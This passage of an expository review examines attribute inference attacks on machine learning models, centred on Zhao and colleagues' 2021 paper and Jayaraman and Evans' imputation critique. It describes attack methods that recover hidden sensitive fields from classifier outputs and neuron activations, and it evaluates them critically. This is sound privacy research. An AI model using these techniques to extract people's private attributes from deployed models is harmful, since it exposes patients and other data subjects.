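# The feasibility of attribute inference attacks on machine learning models: the 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues and the debate over privacy leakage

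## What attribute inference is and where the 2021 paper came from

An attribute inference attack tries to learn a missing fact about a person from a machine learning model trained on that person's record. The attacker already has part of the record, such as a patient's age and length of stay, and uses the model's behaviour to work out the rest. The attack matters because organisations often publish a model, or sell access to it, while keeping the training data private. Researchers disagree about how well it works. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, argued that it fails against classifiers even when an attacker can tell whose records were in the training data. Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, argued that the attacks that do succeed are mostly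 imputation, which means predicting a missing value from known values and population statistics without access to the model.

### A hospital record with one unknown field

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier, a model that sorts records into classes, to predict whether a patient leaving the ward will recover at home, need rehabilitation or come back within a month. For each record, the classifier returns a confidence for each class, such as 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03. The confidences add up to 1, and the class with the highest confidence is the prediction. The records the hospital trained the classifier on are called its members, and all other records are non-members.

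Training reduces a model's errors on the members, often partly by fitting details that do not recur in other patients. Overfitting is the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. A classifier that correctly classifies 99% of members and 80% of new patients has a gap of 19 percentage points.

An attacker with black-box access can submit records and see the outputs, as any customer of a paid prediction service can. White-box access also exposes the model's weights and activations.

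In membership inference, the attacker holds a patient's complete record and wants to know whether it is a member of the training set. If the hospital trained the classifier only on patients with hepatitis, membership reveals the diagnosis. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed that the attack works on commercial services. They trained imitation models whose members they knew, then trained a classifier to tell members from non-members by a model's confidences. Against models built from 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's.

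In attribute inference, the attacker starts with only part of a record. Suppose the attacker knows every field of a member's record except whether the patient has diabetes. Two complete records fit what the attacker knows, one with "yes" in the diabetes field and one with "no". Zhao and colleagues use the term "siblings" for all the complete records that fit what the attacker knows, including the true one. With fifteen unknown yes-or-no fields, there would be 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, siblings.

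### The warfarin study and the correlation objection

The best-known early attack, described by Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), targeted a model for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The proper dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly for genetic reasons, so the model's inputs included a patient's variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, along with age, height, weight and other fields. The model was a linear regression, so it returned the dose as a number rather than a class.

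The attacker in this study knows a patient's actual dose and some or all of the non-genetic fields, and wants the genotype. The attacker runs candidate records with each possible genotype through the model, and weights each candidate by how common its values are in the population and how well the model's output fits the patient's actual dose. The attacker then guesses the genotype with the greatest total weight. Fredrikson and colleagues named this attack model inversion.

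VKORC1 comes in three combinations. Always guessing the most common one is right for 36% of patients. The attack's accuracy was up to 22 percentage points higher, within about 5 points of a model built specifically to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which is right for about 75% of patients.

Most of the attack's 22-point gain in accuracy on VKORC1 did not depend on whether a patient was in the training data. The attack was only 3 points more accurate on the 2,644 training patients than on 853 others. That gap was probably real, because Fredrikson and colleagues still found better predictions for training patients over 100 rounds of cross-validation.

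Shokri and colleagues based a general objection to model inversion on this weakness. They argued that if a model has learned a strong correlation between people's visible traits and a genetic risk, that correlation is a scientific fact about the population. Anyone can use it to draw inferences about people whose data the model's builder never had, and the builder of a model that generalises can't prevent this. In the hospital example, if most older and heavier patients have diabetes, an attacker who guesses "yes" for such a patient will usually be right, and leaving that patient's data out of the training set would not have protected them. Shokri and colleagues therefore proposed to consider only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

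### Two games and a measure of advantage

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, a paper for a computer security conference in 2018, built that restriction into their definitions. They described each attack as a game. The membership game runs as follows:

1. The experimenter draws a training set of *n* records at random from a population and trains the model on it.
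2. The experimenter flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the experimenter picks a random record from the training set. On tails, the experimenter draws a fresh random record from the population.
4. The attacker receives the record, access to the model, the number *n* and the statistics of the population, and answers "member" or "non-member".

The attacker's advantage is the rate of answering "member" on members minus the rate of answering "member" on non-members:

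Membership advantage = Pr("member" | member) − Pr("member" | non-member)

An attacker who answers "member" for 80% of members and 50% of non-members has an advantage of 0.3, while one who always answers "member" has an advantage of 0. Members and non-members come from the same population, so knowing the population does not help, and any advantage has to come through the model.

The attribute game has the same first three steps. In the fourth, the attacker receives the record without its sensitive field and has to name the missing value:

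Attribute advantage = Pr(correct | member) − Pr(correct | non-member)

The subtraction answers the correlation objection. If age and weight let an attacker guess diabetes correctly for 85% of members and 85% of non-members, the advantage is zero. By this measure, the attack on VKORC1 had an advantage of about 0.03, not 0.22.

Yeom and colleagues also considered an alternative measure, which compares the attacker's success on members with the best guess anyone could make without the model. They decided against it because a more accurate model would count as leakier even if it had learned only general trends. They acknowledged that an attacker can inflate the advantage, the measure they kept, by deliberately answering badly whenever a record looks like a non-member.

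### How attribute inference came to look like a by-product

Yeom and colleagues then connected the two games. One direction is simple. Someone who can infer attributes can take a complete record, hide a field, infer it, and answer "member" if the inference was right. This procedure's membership advantage equals the attribute advantage, so attribute inference is at least as hard as membership inference.

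The other direction, using a membership test to infer an attribute, is what matters for the later dispute. An attacker with any working membership test can fill in the diabetes field both ways, test both versions of the record, and keep the one marked as a member. If both are marked as members, the attacker picks the value that is more common in the population, and if neither is, the attacker gives no answer. The attack requires no knowledge of how diabetes relates to the other fields. Membership tests already worked against many models, and a sensitive field often has only a few possible values, so inferring attributes seemed to require little extra work. Yeom and colleagues found that on regression models the attack could far outperform the warfarin method when overfitting was high.

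They also proved a guarantee for a cruder attack, in which the attacker fills in one value at random and reports it if the test accepts. For a field with *m* possible values, the attribute advantage is 1/*m* times the membership advantage (measured, in general, on records the attacker has reconstructed).

This guarantee is weaker than it seems. Imagine a test that accepts every member and rejects every ordinary non-member, but cannot tell a member from its sibling. For a member, the attacker fills in "yes" or "no" at random, the test accepts either, and the answer is right half the time. For a non-member, the test rejects both siblings, so the attacker gives no answer and is never right. The advantage is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2, as the theorem requires, even though the attacker's guesses about members' diabetes are no better than chance. All of the advantage comes from the attacker giving no answer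 for non-members, which is the defect that Yeom and colleagues had pointed out. Trying both siblings helps little with such a test, because it accepts both and the attacker falls back on whichever value is more common in the population.

To infer an attribute, the attacker needs a test that can tell a training record from one that differs only in that attribute. Yeom and colleagues wrote that attribute inference may be "harder" than membership inference.

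### The 2019 workshop paper

Benjamin Zi Hao Zhao, Hassan Jameel Asghar, Raghav Bhaskar and Mohamed Ali (Dali) Kaafar disputed the by-product view on this point in a short 2019 workshop paper, *On Inferring Training Data Attributes in Machine Learning Models*. They proposed that a model that is confident about a member is about equally confident about records close to it. They also defined a harder task, strong membership inference, in which the attacker sees a member and a non-member a set distance apart and has to say which is the member. For yes-or-no data, the distance is the number of fields in which two records differ (the Hamming distance), so the two siblings in the hospital example are at distance 1.

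They tested the idea on neural networks trained on two sets of yes-or-no data, Foursquare check-ins with 467 fields per record and shopping transactions. Their membership test was very simple. It answered "member" if the model's highest confidence exceeded a threshold. They scored it by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. Against ordinary non-members, which were real records left out of training, the AUC was 0.872 on the check-in data. On the shopping data it ranged from 0.548 for a model with 2 classes to 0.794 for one with 100.

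Most of those ordinary non-members, however, differed from every member in many fields. When the four authors made artificial non-members by flipping a few fields of real members, the AUC fell close to 0.5, and it rose only as they flipped more. A test can therefore be good at ordinary membership inference and still be nearly useless for choosing between siblings.

Because the test could not tell members from their near neighbours, Zhao and colleagues proposed an easier goal, approximate attribute inference, in which a guess counts as a success if it lies within a set distance of the true values. To try it on the check-in data, they hid the 15 fields that carry the most information about the class, generated all 32,768 siblings of each target, and chose the sibling with the highest confidence. On average, it was wrong in about 6.5 of the 15 fields, a modest improvement on the 7.5 expected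 from random guessing. They did not compare this result with the same attack on non-members, so some of the improvement may come from patterns that hold for everyone.

In the experiments, the attacker did not use a record's true class, all the data were binary, and every target was a neural network. Zhao, Asghar, Bhaskar and Kaafar listed these limitations as topics for future work, along with the effect of overfitting and the possibility of an attack that does not use a membership test.

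### The authors of the 2021 paper

All four wrote the 2021 paper with Aviral Agrawal, Catisha Coburn, Darren Webb and Peter Dickinson. Zhao was at the University of New South Wales, and Asghar and Kaafar were at Macquarie University in Sydney. All three were also affiliated with Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, where Bhaskar worked too. Agrawal listed affiliations with Macquarie, Data61 and the Goa campus of BITS Pilani in India. Coburn, Webb and Dickinson were from the Cyber and Electronic Warfare Division of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group.

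The Optus Macquarie University Cyber Security Hub funded the work, in partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Group and Data61, through the Next Generation Technologies Fund. Zhao also held an Australian Government research training scholarship. Zhao and colleagues presented the paper at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy, held online in September 2021.

The enlarged group worked through the list from 2019. They gave the attacker the true class, added image data with continuous values and three more kinds of classifier, and varied how much the models overfit. They also offered a proof meant to cover attacks that use no membership test. They concluded that exact attribute inference against classifiers is infeasible, but that approximate inference can succeed.

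## The case that exact attribute inference fails against classifiers

Zhao and colleagues built their case on strong membership inference, the harder task from the 2019 workshop paper. They restated it as a game in which the non-member is a near neighbour of a training record, not a fresh record from the population:

1. The experimenter trains the model and picks a random member.
2. The experimenter flips a fair coin. On heads, the attacker receives that member. On tails, the experimenter draws a record within distance *r* of the member, favouring records that are common in the population, and hands over that one instead.
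3. The attacker, who also has the record's true class and access to the model, answers "member" or "non-member".

Strong membership advantage = Pr("member" | member) − Pr("member" | neighbour)

If 15 yes-or-no fields are unknown, the false candidate records differ from the true one in at most 15 fields. Zhao and colleagues argued that an attacker can't infer exact attributes without being able to tell the true record from these similar ones, and that attackers who do well at ordinary membership inference fail at this.

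### A classifier that leaks membership but hides the attribute

Their Theorem 1 is that success at ordinary membership inference does not guarantee success at the strong version. They proved it by constructing an example, which can be illustrated with patients. Suppose the population consists of pairs of patients. The two patients in a pair have the same outcome and the same record except for the diabetes field, while records from different pairs are far apart. A hospital trains a classifier on a small random sample of these patients. The classifier gives the right class to every training record and to the other record in its pair, and an arbitrary class to everyone else.

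An attacker answers "member" whenever the classifier is right. This correctly identifies every member. For a new patient, usually neither the patient nor the partner was in the training data, so with *k* classes the classifier is right only about one time in *k*. Zhao and colleagues showed that the membership advantage is at least half of (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 0.25 for two classes and approaches 0.5 as *k* grows.

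The same attacker has no advantage in the strong game. The classifier classifies both the member and the partner correctly, so the attacker answers "member" for both. No attacker could do better using the outputs, because the classifier would be identical if the partner had been in the training data instead.

The example establishes only that such classifiers can exist. Whether real ones are this flat around their training records is a matter for experiment.

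### Does attribute inference require strong membership inference?

In Theorem 2, Zhao and colleagues made the more ambitious claim that anyone with an attribute advantage of δ can achieve about the same advantage in the strong membership game. If so, a model that defeats strong membership inference also defeats every attribute attack, including those that use no membership test.

Their proof turns an attribute attacker into a membership attacker in the same way as Yeom and colleagues did, by hiding a field and answering "member" if the attacker guesses it correctly. Write *p*(member), *p*(neighbour) and *p*(fresh) for the rates of right guesses on training records, on their near neighbours and on fresh records. Since δ is *p*(member) − *p*(fresh),

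Strong membership advantage = *p*(member) − *p*(neighbour) = δ + [*p*(fresh) − *p*(neighbour)]

The argument now depends on the term in square brackets. Zhao and colleagues assumed that a record and its near neighbours look equally typical of the population. More exactly, any procedure given a record and information about the population returns "yes" for fresh records at most ε(*r*) more often than for neighbours, where ε(*r*) is tiny when *r* is small. To test this assumption, they used shopping records to train a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to distinguish real data from fakes. That network could hardly distinguish real records from slightly altered ones.

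One of the proof's two faults is that its inequality points the wrong way. The claim needs a strong membership advantage of *at least* δ − ε(*r*). The assumption, as they applied it, gives an advantage of *at most* δ + ε(*r*), which an advantage of zero would also satisfy. This is easy to repair. The assumption covers every procedure, including the one that gives the opposite answers, and applying it to that procedure reverses the inequality.

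The other, more serious fault is that the assumption concerns someone who sees only a record and the population statistics, whereas the attribute attacker also queries the model. A model can respond very differently to a neighbour of a training record and to a fresh record, even when the two look equally typical. The check with the adversarial network does not address this, because that network was not given the classifier's outputs.

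The paired patients from Theorem 1 show that the gap matters. Suppose an attacker runs the random-guess attack of Yeom and colleagues with the membership test from Theorem 1, and so reports the guess only if the classifier gets the class right. By their guarantee, the attribute advantage is half the membership advantage, so it is at least 0.125 with two classes. Yet the strong membership advantage is zero for any attacker who sees only outputs, and ε(*r*) is also zero, because the partner of a random patient is itself a random patient. Theorem 2 is therefore false as stated. It needs the further assumption that the attribute attacker, *with access to the model*, does not recover the hidden field noticeably more often for neighbours of training records than for fresh records.

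The attacker still learns nobody's diabetes status, so the intuition behind the theorem holds in a narrower form. If a model would have been the same whichever sibling was in the training data, its outputs cannot help an attacker choose between the siblings any better than population statistics would. Only experiments can show how closely real classifiers meet this condition.

### Membership attacks on near neighbours

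Zhao and colleagues again used check-in and shopping records, which they call Location and Purchase. Location has 30 classes. Purchase has 599 fields and comes in versions with 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 classes. They added CIFAR, a collection of small photographs with 20 or 100 classes, and reduced each photograph to 50 numbers between −1 and 1.

Zhao and colleagues ran five membership attacks. Three were black-box attacks. One used the model's highest confidence, another used its loss (how far the output is from the true class), and the third used imitation models, as in the attack by Shokri and colleagues. The other two were white-box attacks on federated learning, in which several parties jointly train a model.

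As in 2019, the near neighbours were artificial. Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 members and flipped randomly chosen fields to produce five neighbours of each member at every distance. For CIFAR, they changed the numbers slightly instead.

On Location, the loss attack's AUC was close to 0.5 at distances 1 to 3 and reached about 0.7 at distance 10. Across the datasets, AUC was below 0.6 for records that differed in fewer than five fields. The other attacks followed the same pattern, though not all of them were strong even against ordinary non-members. One white-box attack on Purchase-100 had an AUC of only 0.508 against ordinary non-members, so its failure on near neighbours is to be expected.

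Logistic regression and support vector machines gave similar results to neural networks. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, leaked much more. The confidence attack told their members from ordinary non-members with an AUC of 0.975 on Location and 0.998 on Purchase-100, and it was close to guessing only when the non-members were neighbours that differed in a single field. Zhao and colleagues did not run their attribute attacks, the most important test, on random forests, even though these models leaked the most.

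These attacks may have failed because nobody had designed them to separate near neighbours. Zhao and colleagues therefore retrained the attack that uses imitation models, adding two artificial neighbours of each training example at every distance up to 10. The AUC for close neighbours stayed near 0.5. For distant records it fell towards 0, meaning the attack now rated distant non-members as more member-like than members. A second attempt, with neighbours at distances up to 50, did worse. These failures count against that one attack, but they do not rule out that another attack could learn the task.

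### Exact and approximate attribute inference

Zhao and colleagues adapted the three black-box attacks to infer attributes. As in 2019, they hid the 15 most informative fields, and the attacker guessed whichever of the 32,768 siblings looked most like a member. For CIFAR they hid five numbers, and a guess counted as exact if each number fell in the right range. They also tried hiding only the most informative yes-or-no field.

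For approximate attribute inference, Zhao and colleagues set the permitted distance to the average error of a random guess, which is 7.5 fields out of 15. The table gives the highest advantage that any of the three attacks reached in their experiments.

| Data and number of classes | One field hidden, exact | 15 fields hidden, exact | 15 fields hidden, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, 30 | 0.0700 | 0.0008 | 0.1609 |
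| Purchase, 2 | 0.0069 | 0.0000 | 0.0366 |
| Purchase, 10 | 0.0445 | 0.0056 | 0.0516 |
| Purchase, 20 | 0.0581 | 0.0067 | 0.0541 |
| Purchase, 50 | 0.0815 | 0.0046 | 0.0958 |
| Purchase, 100 | 0.0917 | 0.0051 | 0.1307 |
| CIFAR, 20 (five numbers hidden) | not run | 0.0003 | 0.0339 |
| CIFAR, 100 (five numbers hidden) | not run | 0.0008 | 0.0445 |

Exact inference fails when 15 fields are hidden. Even the attacker's best result, 0.0067, means correctly completing fewer than seven more records per thousand members than per thousand non-members. But the criterion is strict, because a guess with 14 of the 15 fields right counts as a failure.

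The approximate criterion is lenient by comparison. A guess succeeds if at least 8 of the 15 fields are right, which a random guesser manages half the time. The advantage of 0.1609 on Location is a real leak, but a successful attacker may still be wrong about seven fields without knowing which. (In the table of results that Zhao and colleagues published, this figure belongs to the confidence attack. In their text they attribute it to the loss attack, whose figure in the table is 0.1030.)

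Approximate inference also depends on overfitting. On Purchase-100, Zhao and colleagues increased the data from 20,000 to 200,000 records, and the gap between training and test performance shrank from 0.368 to 0.193. The approximate advantage of the attack with imitation models fell from 0.118 to 0.026. Its exact advantage stayed between 0.002 and 0.005, with no clear trend.

The results for a single hidden field are harder to reconcile with the word "infeasible". On Purchase-100, the attacker was right about nine percentage points more often for members than for non-members. That advantage is 18 times the best exact result with 15 hidden fields on the same data. The diabetes example also has only one hidden field. These attacks always name a value, so the advantage cannot come from refusing to answer for non-members. It is probably close to the largest they can achieve, because the hidden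 field was the most informative one.

An attack can gain nine points on one field even if membership tests are close to guessing at distance 1. This is partly because the artificial neighbours differed from members in random fields, many of which hardly affect the output. It is also partly because AUC compares each member with the neighbours of all the members, whereas an attribute attacker compares a record only with its own siblings. Suppose 1,000 members have confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and each member's sibling scores slightly lower than the member but higher than the next member down. The AUC is 0.5005, yet an attacker who compares siblings is right every time. An AUC near 0.5 is therefore weaker evidence against attribute inference than it seems, and the direct results in the table deserve more weight.

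### Why regression models gave a different answer

Yeom and colleagues had found much larger attribute advantages on regression models, and the advantage grew with overfitting. Zhao and colleagues read those results as showing an advantage of up to 0.5 on the warfarin data.

Their theory explains how this can happen. Take an evenly split yes-or-no field, and suppose that changing it moves the model's prediction by τ. The attacker knows the true response and picks the value whose prediction is closer to it. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation σ(train) on members and σ(pop) on everyone else, then

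Attribute advantage = Φ(τ / 2σ(train)) − Φ(τ / 2σ(pop))

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose the field shifts the predicted dose by 4 mg, and the standard deviation of the errors is 1 mg on members and 4 mg on others. The attacker is right for 98% of members and 69% of non-members, an advantage of 0.29. The advantage vanishes if the field has no effect on the prediction. It also vanishes if the effect is so large that the attacker is right about everyone. In this setting it can never exceed 0.5.

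Zhao and colleagues explained the conflicting results by what the attacker knows. In regression, the true response is a precise number. If a patient's dose is 31 mg and the model predicts 31 mg for one sibling record and 35 mg for the other, the attacker would choose the first. In classification, the true response is one of a few labels, and the model may assign both sibling records to the same class with nearly full confidence.

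This is plausible, but they did not test it by running their attacks on regression models. A numerical response is also not enough for an attack to succeed. When Yeom and colleagues attacked a regression model that predicted Netflix ratings, none of their attacks could effectively infer whether a user had rated a particular film. The attacks differed too. On the warfarin data, the most effective attack tried every value with a membership test. Some of its advantage may come from making no guess about non-members, which the attacks in the 2021 paper could not do.

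### Newer membership attacks

Membership inference has improved markedly since the attacks that Zhao and colleagues tested. The confidence and loss attacks apply the same threshold to every record, so they confuse non-members that are easy to classify with members that are hard to classify. Newer attacks calibrate for each record. The best known, LiRA (the Likelihood Ratio Attack), trains reference models with and without a record, then checks which group the target model's confidence on that record resembles. Calibration removes much of the variation between records that can hide a difference between near neighbours, so these attacks might be expected to distinguish them better.

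On images, membership inference attacks have mostly failed to distinguish training records from similar records outside the training set. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, tested calibrated attacks on non-members that resembled identified members, and found false alarm rates up to several thousand times higher than on the dataset as a whole. They concluded that the attacks detect memorised groups of similar records but cannot reliably tell which record in the group the model trained on. For text, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, proposed a definition of membership that allows for this limit by treating the near neighbours of a training record as approximate members.

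Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, found the same effect while looking for a substitute for reference models that takes less compute. They used an image generator to make variations of a training image and submitted them to the classifier. Close variations scored like members, and only looser ones scored like non-members.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. They trained image classifiers with and without a target image, keeping slightly shifted or transformed copies of it in the training data in both cases. For the 24 most exposed images, LiRA's performance without any such copies corresponded to an AUC of about 0.78. With eight copies, adapted versions of LiRA and RMIA, another modern attack, had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53, even when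 the attacker knew the copies and queried them.

That result only partly supports the 2021 argument. With a single copy, performance still corresponded to an AUC of about 0.66. The result also addressed a different question, since attribute inference usually involves one sibling that was in the training data and others that were not.

Liu and colleagues also found that the pattern does not hold for language models. They trained GPT-2 either to classify news articles or to predict their text, using the same articles for both tasks and including paraphrases of each target article in the training data. The AUC for detecting the exact article was 0.53 for the classifier and 1.00 for the language model. This comparison suggests that Zhao and colleagues were right to limit their claim to classifiers.

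Some evidence points the other way even for classifiers. Tao and Shokri (2024), in *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, found that mirroring a training image could cut its membership score from a high value to zero if the classifier had not seen mirrored images in training. People see a mirror image as similar to the original, but most of its pixels differ, so it is not a near neighbour in the 2021 paper's sense.

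Tao and Shokri also came closest to the attribute setting. They hid fields in Purchase-100 records, leaving 1,024 candidates for each record, and applied LiRA and RMIA to a sample of the candidates. Combining the candidates' scores raised the AUC by 0.9 points for LiRA and 2.6 points for RMIA over testing a single best guess. But they tested whether *any* of the candidates was in the training data, not which one. None of these studies tested whether a calibrated attack can pick out the only sibling that a classifier trained on.

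## The case that successful attribute inference is mostly imputation

The 2021 paper compared an attacker's success on members and non-members. Jayaraman and Evans, in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared an attacker who has the model with one who does not. They found that seeing a model's outputs rarely helps an attacker who already knows the population well, so most successful attacks amount to imputation. However, they also found that an attacker who can read the model's neurons learns a good deal.

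### Imputation and the black-box attacks

Survey researchers have studied imputation since the 1970s as a way to fill gaps in their data. The imputer picks the likeliest value of the missing field, given the known fields:

Imputed value = the value *t* with the highest Pr(*t* | known fields)

If 70% of patients with a certain age, weight and length of stay do not have diabetes, the imputer predicts no diabetes for all of them. Jayaraman and Evans estimated these probabilities with a neural network trained on complete records from outside the target model's training set.

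In their simplest black-box attack, the attacker ignores these probabilities and picks the sibling that gives the highest confidence in the record's true class. In the combined attack, the attacker multiplies that confidence by the imputer's probability:

Score(*t*) = Pr(*t* | known fields) × confidence in the true class with *t* filled in

Suppose the imputer gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" a probability of 0.7, and the model's confidence in the patient's true outcome is 0.9 with "yes" and 0.8 with "no". An attack based on confidence alone would choose "yes". The combined attack multiplies each probability by the matching confidence, which gives 0.27 for "yes" and 0.56 for "no", so it chooses "no". It would choose "yes" only if the model's confidence were more than 7/3 times as high with "yes" as with "no".

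Even an overturned answer may reveal nothing about the training data. If the model's confidence equals the true frequency of that outcome among similar patients, then by Bayes' rule the score is proportional to the probability of *t* given the known fields and the class. The combined attack is then imputation with the class as an additional known field.

### Earlier attacks compared with imputation

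Jayaraman and Evans built two datasets for their tests. Texas-100X has 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, and the classifier predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 has 1,676,013 records from the US Census Bureau, and the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. They trained a neural network on 50,000 records from each dataset. The Texas-100X model overfitted noticeably, with 61% accuracy on its training records and 46% on new ones. The Census19 model hardly overfitted, with 88% accuracy on training records and 86% on new ones.

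One of the attacks they tested was new at the time. Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, reasoning that a model is more likely to classify a record correctly and confidently if the record contains the value used in training. The attacker tries every value of the hidden field. If only one value makes the model predict the true class, the attacker picks it. If several do, the attacker picks the one that gives the model the highest confidence, and if none does, the one that gives it the lowest. Mehnaz and colleagues found that the attack clearly outperformed both random guessing and always guessing the most common value. But neither baseline uses the known fields, so the comparison could not rule out imputation.

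The table gives the accuracy that Jayaraman and Evans measured for each method.

| Method | Census19, gender | Census19, race | Texas-100X, gender | Texas-100X, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest value | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Imputation | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Yeom and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Confidence alone | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
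| Confidence × imputation | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Mehnaz and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

(The slides for their talk give the "confidence alone" figures under the name of Yeom and colleagues. The paper lists the two attacks separately, as here.)

In most columns, the earlier attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. For race, which has seven possible values, two of the attacks were right only 6% of the time, less than half the rate of guessing at random. Only the combined attack consistently outperformed imputation, and in three of the four columns it did so by just one or two percentage points.

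Jayaraman and Evans wrote that imputation outperformed all the attacks except the combined one. But in their own results for gender in Census19, confidence alone and the attack by Mehnaz and colleagues both reached 0.63, against 0.59 for imputation. Both attacks use the person's true income class, whereas the paper's imputation formula uses only the other fields. The gap probably arises because income is related to gender. If so, the four extra points also reflect a population pattern, which imputation could have found if it had used the person's income class.

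### Scoring only the most confident guesses

An attack can be accurate overall and still fail on the guesses that matter most for privacy. About 28% of the patients in Texas-100X are Hispanic, so an attacker who always answers "not Hispanic" is right about 72% of the time without identifying any Hispanic patients. Jayaraman and Evans therefore proposed sensitive value inference, in which the attacker looks for records with one particular value, usually an uncommon one, and selects only those most likely to have it.

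Each attack ranked 10,000 candidates drawn from the training data by how likely they were to have the sensitive value. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are correct, was then measured for the top 100. Random selection would give a PPV of 0.28 for Hispanic ethnicity in the patient data and 0.06 for Asian race in Census19.

They also varied how much the attacker knows about the population by providing 5,000, 500 or 50 complete records from outside the training set. In the table, "with imputation" means that a decision tree trained on those records combines the two scores.

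| Attack | Hispanic: 5,000 records | 500 | 50 | Asian: 5,000 records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Confidence alone | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Confidence with imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Neurons alone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Neurons with imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

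Using the model's confidence alone was no better than picking patients at random. Adding it to imputation did not help an attacker with 5,000 outside records, and most of the gains with fewer records were within the margin of error. Jayaraman and Evans examined the decision tree for the attacker with 5,000 records and found that it relied almost entirely on the imputer's score.

### Reading the neurons

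The bottom two rows of the table come from a white-box attack, which works as follows:

1. The attacker takes the outside records, whose ethnicity is known, and changes the ethnicity field to "Hispanic" wherever it was something else.
2. The attacker runs these records through the model and looks for neurons that are more active for the patients who really are Hispanic than for those whose field was changed.
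3. The attacker keeps the ten neurons with the strongest correlation. For Texas-100X, these correlations were at least about 0.27 on average.
4. For each candidate, the attacker fills in "Hispanic" and averages the activity of the ten neurons, giving more weight to those with stronger correlations. The candidates with the highest averages are the attacker's guesses.

With 5,000 outside records, this attack did worse than imputation alone, and combining the two gave no clear gain. With 500 or 50, it did much better. At 50 records, about half of the 100 patients it flagged were Hispanic, while imputation fell below the base rate. The model was trained on 50,000 records, so an attacker with few records could use what it had learned about the population.

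The attack also found some people whom a well-informed imputer would miss. In Texas-100X, an average of 76 candidates had a low imputation score and a very high neuron score, even when the imputer had 5,000 outside records. About 39 of them (51%) were Hispanic, which is well above the base rate, but an attacker who guessed that all 76 were Hispanic would be wrong about nearly half.

Some of the attack's lead over imputation may be due to a poor imputer. On Census19, imputation scored 0.55 with 50 outside records and only 0.25 with 500, although more data should help. On Texas-100X, 50 records from the right population gave 0.24, while 50 from the seven largest hospitals, a skewed sample, gave 0.40. These erratic results suggest the neural network used for imputation was badly suited to small samples. The white-box result is good evidence that the model contains useful information about the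 population, but the size of the attack's lead over imputation is less certain.

### Leakage about the population or about the training data

Jayaraman and Evans interpreted the white-box result as leakage about the population. In their view, the model has learned how ethnicity relates to the other fields, for members and non-members alike.

The design of the attack supports this. The attacker chooses the neurons using only outside records, so those neurons must respond to patterns that hold beyond the training set. The attacker also sets the ethnicity field to "Hispanic" in every record before running it through the model, so only the other fields can make the neurons respond differently to different outside records. In effect, the attacker uses the neurons to impute ethnicity from the other fields.

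Jayaraman and Evans's direct tests are weaker, and do not establish their conclusion that a record's presence in the training data has no effect on its exposure. They reported PPVs of 0.49 on members and 0.48 on non-members, but only for a model trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record and is meant to keep that gap small. They also retrained the Texas-100X model without the 39 or so most exposed patients, and about 23 of them remained exposed. Being in the training data cannot explain the exposure of those 23. It might explain the exposure of the other 15 or so, but the change might also just reflect the randomness of retraining, since about 11 other patients became exposed at the same time.

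They also misdescribed the 2021 paper as concluding that attribute inference fails when membership inference fails. Zhao and colleagues actually claimed that attribute inference can fail *even when membership inference succeeds*.

The findings of Zhao and colleagues are compatible with those of Jayaraman and Evans. If attackers succeed mainly by imputation, they should do about equally well on members and non-members, and the gaps between the two groups were mostly small in the 2021 experiments. But imputation cannot explain the nine-point gap on Purchase-100, where Zhao and colleagues had hidden the field most informative about the class. A patient's ethnicity probably has much less effect on which operation a model predicts, so Jayaraman and Evans may have chosen a field on which black-box attacks were bound to do badly.

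### Attacks on high-risk groups

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) argued in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* that averages over a whole dataset hide groups in which the sensitive field is strongly correlated with the class, and that an attacker can find those groups without outside data.

Suppose the hidden field is marital status and the model predicts whether a person's income is high or low. For each person in a group, the attacker fills in "married" and then "single" and records the model's confidence each time. The attacker plots these pairs of confidences and fits one line for high earners and another for low earners. In a group where marriage and income are closely linked, the lines point in clearly different directions. The attacker attacks only the groups with the largest angles between the lines.

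Kabir and colleagues used the attack of Mehnaz and colleagues and a variant that needs only the predicted class. In the variant, the attacker collects the records for which exactly one value of the sensitive attribute makes the target model predict the correct class, then trains another model on them to predict the attribute for the remaining records.

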